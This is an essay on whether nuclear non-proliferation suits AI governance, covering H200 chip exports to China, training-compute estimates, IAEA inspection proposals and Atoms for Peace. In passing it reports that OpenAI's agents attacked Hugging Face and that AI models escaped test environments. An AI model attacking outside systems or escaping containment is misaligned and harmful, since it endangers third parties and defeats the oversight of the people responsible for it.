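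In April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read a version of the remark to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called the comparison "lunacy". When Patel tried a milder one, between compute and enriched uranium, Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and said the same logic would apply to memory chips or electricity. Patel replied that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory chips.

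At Stanford, Huang said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family, but recommends atomic bombs to nobody (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). His argument works against Amodei's version of the comparison but not against Patel's. Most of those billion people have a chip for playing games, while the controls are aimed at large quantities of data-centre chips. Uranium is also common, in granite and seawater, and causes concern only when someone concentrates it.

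Huang's more serious argument was that China already had enough chips, energy and researchers to train dangerous models, so a ban would only give Huawei the market.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the chips, but in July Kessler told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Beijing was holding up the deliveries because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. In August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, under Chinese import licences that kept most of each company's allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)).

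By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, Reuters reported, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to China in the past quarter and was no longer shipping them (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). The company gave no reason for stopping. Huang, the loudest advocate of the sales, had left his post the week before.

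The two figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips. There may be an innocent explanation, such as chips that Nvidia had shipped but not yet booked as sold. Still, an outsider can't tell within a factor of six how many chips one company legally sent to one country. A government that wanted a bomb also seems unlikely to leave plutonium in a warehouse to encourage local producers.

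### How many chips a training run needs

The biggest problem with comparing AI chips to plutonium is that developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer chips.

Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and H200 give about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Real runs achieve less than that, because chips spend time waiting for data. Meta reported between 38 and 43 percent in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so take 40 percent. Ninety days is an assumption, but a realistic length for a large run. The number of chips is then:

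5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 160,000

Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to a third each year, or to a sixth in a faster case.

| Years later | Chips, threefold gains | Chips, sixfold gains | Plutonium for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 8 kg |
| 1 | 54,000 | 27,000 | 8 kg |
| 2 | 18,000 | 4,500 | 8 kg |

The 8 kg is the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The IAEA uses the figure for accounting, and a bomb can be made with less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the US Energy Department has since disclosed that 4 kg can be enough. Decades of work by weapons designers therefore reduced the requirement by about a third, while in the slower case above, two years of work on algorithms reduces the number of chips by almost nine-tenths.

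The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which compared language models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a decrease of nearly threefold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months. After two years, that range gives between about 6,000 and 49,000 chips. A sixfold rate is a little faster than the fastest rate in that range. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in his January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

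Even that wide range leaves out some uncertainty. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they find software flaws, and their data end in 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured progress came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. If so, someone with few chips gains less from new algorithms than the table suggests.

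With those caveats, the table shows roughly what the H200 sales meant. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could do the original run in about 24 days. A company with 10,000 chips would need four years, but if it first waited two years for gains of threefold a year, the run would then take a little over five months.

### What gets past a chip control

Chips matter less once somebody has trained a model, because even a perfect export ban would not stop a thief from copying the weights or anyone from downloading an open-weight model. Klyman and Piliero thought that governments could limit who builds the most advanced models, but that stopping them from spreading afterwards would be "next to impossible".

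A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them written with the help of its strong R1 model. For comparison, DeepSeek trained one of the same small models directly by trial and error, which took far more computing power and produced much weaker reasoning. Fissile material can't be copied this way, since nobody can make plutonium from information alone.

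But DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require powerful models and large-scale training. Distillation helps a developer follow others who have already trained stronger models.

Instead of importing chips, a company can rent time on chips in another country and "dial in remotely", as one speaker put it in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that it could not legally have delivered to China.

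Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same rule finally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on exports of model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

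The limit is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would take about 53 years to complete the training run in the example. After two years of sixfold annual gains, they would take about 18 months, so BIS will probably have to lower the limit to keep the same effect.

One advantage of renting for the government is that the chips stay where the provider can watch them. The provider can cut off a suspicious customer's access, whereas a plutonium supplier has no way to disable material it has already delivered.

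The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which recommend products and videos. The exemption illustrates how much ordinary business runs on these chips. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear weapons are much easier to control because there is a clear line between civilian and military programmes. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to weapons grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors have specific activities to look for. AI has no such line, because a model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help somebody make a nerve agent.

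The line between civilian and military nuclear material is less sharp than the comparison suggests. France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel, and enriching uranium for ordinary reactors takes most of the work needed to bring it to weapons grade. But a chip gives inspectors even less to examine than nuclear material does. Accounting can show where a chip is but not what it is computing, and any international inspectorate for AI would face the same problem.

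They concluded that governments should put less effort into containing AI and more into agreeing how to use it. One precedent they drew on was the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other while keeping all their ships.

### Why large numbers of chips still matter

Chip controls remain useful even as training requirements fall, because the leading companies keep advancing. When training becomes cheaper, they spend the savings on training a better model, as Amodei argued in his essay on DeepSeek. The 4,500 chips in the table would reproduce a two-year-old result, and by then the best developers would be using several hundred thousand chips for a stronger model.

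David Feith, a former White House official, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that compute was likely to be the decisive factor in the competition with China, because frontier AI increasingly rewards scale (Feith (2026)). Estimates of America's advantage vary. The Center for AI Safety credits the United States with 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China with 15 percent. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power. Huang told him in the same interview that China had plenty and that America had a hundred times more than anywhere else. If that hundredfold figure is even roughly right, "plenty" must mean enough to train one dangerous model but too little to keep up with the United States.

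Using a model widely also takes many chips. Patel's example was hacking, where a million copies of a skilled model are much more dangerous than a thousand. Running a model takes about two operations per learned number for each token, so a model with 100 billion learned numbers needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Assuming a chip runs at a tenth of its top speed, it produces 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies each writing 50 tokens a second. A thousand copies then need 100 chips, and a million need 100,000.

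A government can therefore use chip controls to limit how many copies of an AI system a rival runs, and to keep its own developers ahead for a while. Patel thought American companies could use that time to fix their software. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on how quickly rivals catch up, and on how much faster they build their own chips when they can't buy American ones.

This is still much less than controls on plutonium can do. A state without fissile material cannot build nuclear weapons, however good its physicists are. China had fewer and worse chips than the United States throughout these four years, but its companies still produced some of the world's best open-weight models. Amodei could justifiably have said that selling H200s would reduce America's lead, but he claimed far more by comparing the sale to handing over finished nuclear weapons.

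## Proposals for an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI

The United States wrote its chip controls alone, but since 2023 several company heads and UN officials have asked for something closer to the nuclear system, in which an international agency sends inspectors to check that countries are keeping an agreement. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). How well that model would suit AI depends on what IAEA inspectors do and why governments let them in.

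### From a blog post to the Security Council

The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who were then leading the company. It said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a developer deployed a model. *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make this practical. Smaller projects, including open-source ones, would not face licences or audits. The proposal did not explain why a government would admit the inspectors.

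Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. He raised the idea again in July at the Security Council's first meeting on AI. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su and Jia, 2025), a Chinese critique of the nuclear analogy, says the idea attracted wide attention there.

An advisory group that Guterres appointed was more cautious. In September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel and a regular discussion among governments, and suggested that states consider an agency with powers of verification only if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly created the panel and the discussion forum in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence, and governments exchange views at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither body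 has the power to enter data centres.

In 2025 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Hassabis answered by calling for an international institution similar to the IAEA (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*).

When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, recalled that nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern at its founding, according to the Stimson Center. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the council that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international organisations to claim "centralized control" over AI or to govern it globally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

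A year later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the subject dominated the General Assembly. A diplomat running to succeed Guterres called for regulating AI like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for a campaign group, reports that the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards on AI were "unravelling", and that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.

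Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and a system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). He also wanted governments to be able to verify each other's commitments, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. This was narrower than OpenAI's 2023 request, since countries could agree to most of it without creating a powerful inspectorate. The day before the briefing, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

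In November Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to hold them to that deadline.

### How inspectors look for missing plutonium

A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons has to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and describe the plants that handle it. The plants keep accounts of what arrives, leaves and stays in stock, and inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material. The inspectors count containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation to confirm the contents match the label, and send small samples to a laboratory. They can then close a container with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and leave a camera running nearby. On the next visit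 they check the seal and the recording instead of measuring everything again.

The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium) early enough for governments to react. It tries to do this within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within about three months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel.

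At regular intervals the inspectors draw up a balance:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Take an invented plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. It starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 207 kg:

200 + 800 − 790 − 207 = 3 kg

The missing 3 kg doesn't mean that anyone has stolen plutonium, because every figure in the balance is a measurement. Finished plutonium powder is fairly easy to measure, but the spent fuel coming in is intensely radioactive and contains many other elements. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 4 kg for receipts, 1 kg for shipments and 2 kg for each of the two stocks. If the errors are independent, the error in the balance is the square root of the sum of their squares:

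√(2² + 4² + 1² + 2²) = √25 = 5 kg

A 3 kg shortfall is well within the measurement error, which has a standard deviation of about 5 kg. To average no more than one false alarm in 20 years, inspectors have to ignore any shortfall below about 8.2 kg, or 1.645 standard deviations. They would then miss a theft of 8 kg over the year, enough for a bomb, slightly more than half the time. A theft would have to reach about 16 kg for them to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

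Real plants have had worse balances. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that the accounts of its Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kg of plutonium short after 25 years of operation. It later reduced the figure to 59 kg, mainly by correcting its estimates of how much had gone into waste or decayed, and there was no sign of theft. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on seals and cameras, and draw up balances more often at plants like this one so that less material passes through between balances.

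### What an AI inspector could check

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one instead of weighing them. If a data centre's records show 115,000 chips and inspectors find 114,990, measurement error can't explain the difference, so either ten chips are missing or the records are wrong. But the records cover only declared chips, and many chips have already reached China through grey markets.

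Inspectors could also look for the data centres. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, a training run on 160,000 chips, roughly what Grok 4 needed, would draw about 220 megawatts, as much as about 190,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a data centre that large, along with its cooling equipment and power lines, though a developer could spread the work over several smaller sites. Photographs also don't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

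In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect secret training of banned models. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights the chip was using, and the developer would keep detailed records of every large training run. An inspector could later pick a snapshot, ask which run it came from, and repeat a small part of that run to see whether the result matched. Snapshots from a secretly trained model would match none of the developer's declared runs.

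Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a banned run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all the chips used for the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This assumes that each of those chips holds a snapshot that would reveal the run and that nobody has erased. Plutonium inspectors can't rely on sampling in this way, because someone can take enough for a bomb from a single room.

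Chipmakers would first have to build this software and make it very hard to tamper with. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They thought these could eventually work together, but warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

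Model weights are the hardest thing to account for. Inspectors can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to confirm that a company is deploying the model that testers examined. But a hash doesn't help them find extra copies, which can fit on a portable drive.

Inspectors admitted to a country today could count chips at declared sites, seal equipment, compare electricity use with declared activity, interview staff, and test models that companies handed over. AISI already tests models with the companies' consent, but it also needed the US government to allow this. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving AISI early access to their models and lifted the block only in October 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Chinese or Russian inspectors would presumably have more trouble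 getting access.

Su and Jia argue that regulating AI poses a more basic problem, because nobody can reliably say in advance what the danger will be. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is and uses material accounting to track where it is. An AI inspector with a perfect record of a training run would still have to work out whether the resulting model was dangerous, and could test only for dangers that somebody had thought of.

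### The plan that failed and the inspections that followed

The first American proposal to the UN went much further than inspection. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Oppenheimer helped write, argued that inspectors could not adequately police countries that ran their own dangerous nuclear plants, since the same work could serve a power programme or a bomb. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country doing such work on its own would then obviously be breaking the rules, whatever it said about its intentions. OpenAI's leaders proposed roughly the arrangement the report rejected, in which developers keep doing the dangerous work under inspection.

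Bernard Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946 and added a condition that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the new system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and insisted on keeping its Security Council veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, calls the American offer "unprecedented and noble". To Moscow, it was a request to stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. A country with a lead in AI would face similar suspicion if it proposed that everyone stop and let in inspectors.

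The IAEA, which grew out of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, had a much smaller job when it started in 1957. Countries ran their own plants, and for years the agency inspected only particular reactors and shipments. The NPT gave it far more to do by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they gained access to civilian technology and a promise of disarmament from the five nuclear-weapon states, which did not have to accept the same inspections.

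A treaty on AI would need to offer countries something in return for accepting its rules. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested that only countries with good enough domestic regulation should be able to have powerful chips, according to Minval. Access to chips would then be the reward. That might attract countries that want to train their own models, but others could download an open-weight model without joining the treaty.

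When OpenAI made its proposal, Quartz objected that the IAEA's "mixed record" offered little reassurance. The agency's best-known failure was in Iraq. Before 1991, its inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb elsewhere on the same site. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge and later abandoned.

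The IAEA had been checking what countries declared, and Iraq had left the important things out of its declarations. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. Some countries have never brought it into force. An AI agency that visited only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made with Iraq, and it would have no equivalent of swabbing. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but a training run leaves mainly heat and a record of electricity use.

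The inspectors did much better in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Samples showed that it had separated plutonium more than once, and the agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from this work. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision and made the 1994 reactor deal with the United States, then expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and left the treaty the next month. The agency had detected the violation, but only governments could punish it, and they could not agree on anything strong enough to stop the programme.

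In the days before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, repeatedly said he could not be sure that Iran's enrichment was entirely peaceful, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026). Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack. By 2026 he could say only that almost half of Iran's uranium stockpile was "probably" still at an underground site in Isfahan. An AI inspector who reported doubts about a country's data centre could expect to be accused of giving that country's rivals a similar excuse.

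### The case against the model, and the replies

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, think the IAEA would be the wrong model even if its record were better. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI depends on nothing like that. Chips come closest, but restricting them only works until competitors catch up.

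These critics also point out that AI has uses throughout the economy and is not itself a weapon. Its strategic value rises gradually with its performance, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb greatly changes a country's position. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization. They warn that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" would take time away from more practical work.

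Horowitz and Kahn are right about most AI, but OpenAI's leaders wanted inspections only for projects on the way to superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make it more like the bomb, but they call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". The disagreement is largely about whether such a system is coming. Their doubts were easier to share in June 2025 than after the attack on Hugging Face a year later, although that attack fell far short of superintelligence.

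The word "cartel" also fits the countries that restrict nuclear exports better than it fits IAEA inspectors, who verify what a country has regardless of who supplied it. The alternatives involve some international checking too. The civil aviation organisation audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and governments accept the audits because they want their planes to land in other countries. Access to foreign markets may be a more promising incentive for AI than the NPT's, since companies want to sell their models abroad.

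A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* objected for a different reason, arguing that the comparison makes the nuclear record look better than it is. According to Minval's Russian version, many countries gave up the bomb for reasons that had little to do with inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan yielded to American pressure backed by promises of protection. Sweden and Switzerland gave up because of the cost, while Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to build it anyway. The world has also been lucky to avoid nuclear war, since a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

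This is a good answer to anyone who gives the NPT all the credit. But it doesn't show that inspections are useless, because a government has to know about another country's weapons programme before it can put pressure on it. Bhaskar Chakravorti, who defended the nuclear comparison in *Foreign Policy* in March 2026, counts the brinkmanship and inadequate institutions of the early nuclear years as part of the likeness, according to Libnanews (2026). He sees that poor record as a reason to study the comparison.

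The *Foreign Affairs* essay also notes that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, adds that the recent escapes of AI models from test environments are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage. Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary, had already drawn on the same history to argue that governments must not wait for such a shock before making rules (Statement's *British Foreign Secretary Warns of Hiroshima Moment for AI*).

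Both arguments probably overstate Hiroshima's role in bringing about international nuclear controls. The Baruch Plan stalled less than a year and a half after the bombing, the IAEA took 12 years to appear, and the NPT took nearly 25 to enter into force. Governments have also agreed on limits without a disaster, as when they banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967. That was much easier than giving up AGI would be, though, because nobody had put nuclear weapons in orbit, while companies are already selling weaker forms of AI.

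A less ambitious part of the IAEA's work may be easier to copy. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, its members adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Amodei's request for incident reports resembles this convention, as does an open letter from about 400 scientists in October 2026. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of security incidents. Such a body wouldn't need to know where every chip was, but it would depend on companies and governments to report their own failures. The Soviet Union took more than two days to announce Chernobyl, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout, but other countries may have no comparable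 way to detect an AI accident.

A full inspectorate for AI looks unlikely for now. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October that the spread of AI would be too hard to control. The lack of great-power support is at least as big an obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union backed IAEA inspections during the Cold War because both wanted fewer countries to have the bomb, and the inspections applied mainly to other countries. Inspectors of frontier AI would have to start with American and Chinese companies, and the American government has said it will not accept them.

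## Atoms for Peace as a model for sharing AI abroad

Many countries let nuclear inspectors in because they wanted nuclear technology. President Eisenhower began that exchange with his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. Some analysts want the United States to offer other countries a similar exchange for AI. American officials already promote AI exports, but they ask for very different things in return.

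### From a fuel bank to a trade in reactors

Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union already had the bomb and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. In the speech, he did not offer reactors or ask recipients to sign a pledge (full text in the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace*, 1953). He thought the plan could begin without worldwide inspections, which he said caused "irritations and mutual suspicions".

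The plan also had a Cold War purpose. C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, wrote the early drafts of the speech, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Two days after giving it, Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much material as the Soviets and still improve its relative position. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

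The fuel bank never became important, and governments made direct deals instead. A 1954 law let the United States supply nuclear materials and equipment to countries that guaranteed not to use them for any military purpose. Turkey signed the first such agreement in 1955, and about 40 countries had one by the end of the decade. The United States offered up to $350,000 towards a research reactor, leased the fuel for it, and trained foreign engineers at a laboratory near Chicago.

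Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, warned his American counterpart in 1954 that power reactors would spread the material for bombs, since they make plutonium as they run. The Soviets soon offered reactors to their own allies anyway.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor as development aid. The reactor, later called Cirus, started up near Mumbai in 1960. The United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water, which let the reactor run on natural uranium, so India could make the fuel itself. Reactors of this kind also produce plutonium well suited to weapons.

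India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. The suppliers had no right to inspect, because they had signed the agreements in 1956, before the IAEA existed. By the mid-1960s India had built a plant that could extract plutonium from the spent fuel.

Both suppliers came to suspect that India might test a nuclear device. The United States told India in 1970 that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of the promise, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning in 1971. Indian officials replied that an explosion could be peaceful. This was more plausible then than it sounds now, since both superpowers had been studying how to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. On 18 May 1974, India set off a device containing plutonium from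 Cirus and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had never joined the NPT, so it broke no treaty. In 1998, it tested devices that it openly called weapons.

Canada suspended its nuclear help within days, but Cirus kept running until 2010.

Aid may have mattered less than this story suggests. India had able physicists and a strong motive, having lost a border war to China in 1962 and watched China test a bomb two years later. It eventually built a larger plutonium-producing reactor of its own. Cirus probably sped up the Indian bomb by some years rather than causing it, though nobody can be sure.

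### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries year by year, controlling for influences such as industrial capacity and conflict with neighbours. Countries that had received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get the bomb, especially if they faced military threats. By his count, only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France started weapons programmes without earlier civilian help, and they did so before such help was generally available.

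Critics replied in the same journal, *International Security*, the following year. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, argued that the danger comes from sensitive help, such as supplying a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, rather than from civilian cooperation in general. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that privately wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, and no data set records those private intentions.

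Nicholas Miller reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes between 1954 and 2000 were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. He argued that a power programme gives a country useful skills but also draws foreign attention and gives it more to lose from sanctions. The two disagree partly because Fuhrmann counted agreements that cover research reactors like Cirus, while Miller looked at nuclear power.

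Both could be largely right, because weapons programmes are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country without aid has a 0.2 percent chance of starting one in any year, and that aid triples this to 0.6 percent. Over 20 years the chances are:

without aid: 1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 4 percent

with aid: 1 − 0.994²⁰ ≈ 11 percent

Aid would then be a serious risk factor, and nearly nine in ten recipients would still never start a programme.

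*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, supports something like Kroenig's distinction. It found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle through the IAEA itself were more likely to engage in weapons programmes. For AI, the corresponding choice is between selling access to a model that stays on the supplier's servers and handing over chips or model weights. A recipient of chips or weights can keep using them after falling out with the supplier, as India did with its reactor.

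### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, made the most explicit proposal to copy Eisenhower's program. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) calls on the United States and its democratic allies to lead a group of countries bound by three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes and share the benefits of safe systems, above all with poorer countries. They would also coordinate export controls and other measures to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments.

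Each commitment is meant to make the others easier to accept. Shared benefits are meant to compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the controls are meant to keep countries from gaining an advantage by staying out. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which a country could not import advanced chips until an international agency had certified its AI regulation.

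O'Keefe anticipated the problem that arose with India, warning that a country might defect "but still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. Several of the benefits he suggested would avoid this, including subsidised access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, and cash. He also admitted that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that some people in poorer countries feel the IAEA's sharing programmes have fallen short of their aspirations.

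His plan is fairer than Atoms for Peace in one respect, because the suppliers would accept rules too. Under Eisenhower's program, recipient countries gave up military use while the United States kept building bombs. But requiring suppliers to follow rules also makes the plan hard to start. The United States, as the leading supplier, would have to regulate its own companies to a common international standard, and the Trump administration has rejected international control of AI.

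### What the United States offers

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. Companies form consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The program's purpose, according to the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), is to preserve American leadership and reduce dependence on "AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Eisenhower had a similar motive for Atoms for Peace, which he recorded in his diary but did not state publicly.

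Nearly all the conditions fall on the sellers. An American company must lead each consortium. The Commerce Department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from the United States, and American owners must normally control the model. The rules exclude Chinese companies almost entirely, as Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains. Sellers must describe how they will secure the software, and the usual export licensing rules still apply. But the notice does not require buyers to pledge peaceful use, and it lists defence among the applications a package can include.

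Some supporters want more military sharing. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, told the Commerce Department that the programme should help make shared AI tools for reconnaissance and surveillance part of America's alliances with Japan and South Korea. It also wanted priority for countries that had shown commitment to US economic security interests, whereas the 1954 law required buyers to promise how they would use what they received.

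Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026 (International Trade Administration, 2026). On 16 November Commerce approved the first 33 consortia under a new name, the American SI Exports Program, which takes "SI" from Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The consortia are led by 19 companies, several of which lead more than one (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). Approval brings faster licence reviews, help from American diplomats and referrals for federal loans, but no contract. A second phase, due to open on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering the whole package (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

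It is too early to say whether the programme changes what anyone buys. Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) warned that the programme might merely approve deals the industry would have made anyway. As a remedy, the think tank CNAS (2025) had suggested spending public money mainly in "swing markets", strategically important countries where companies may invest too little.

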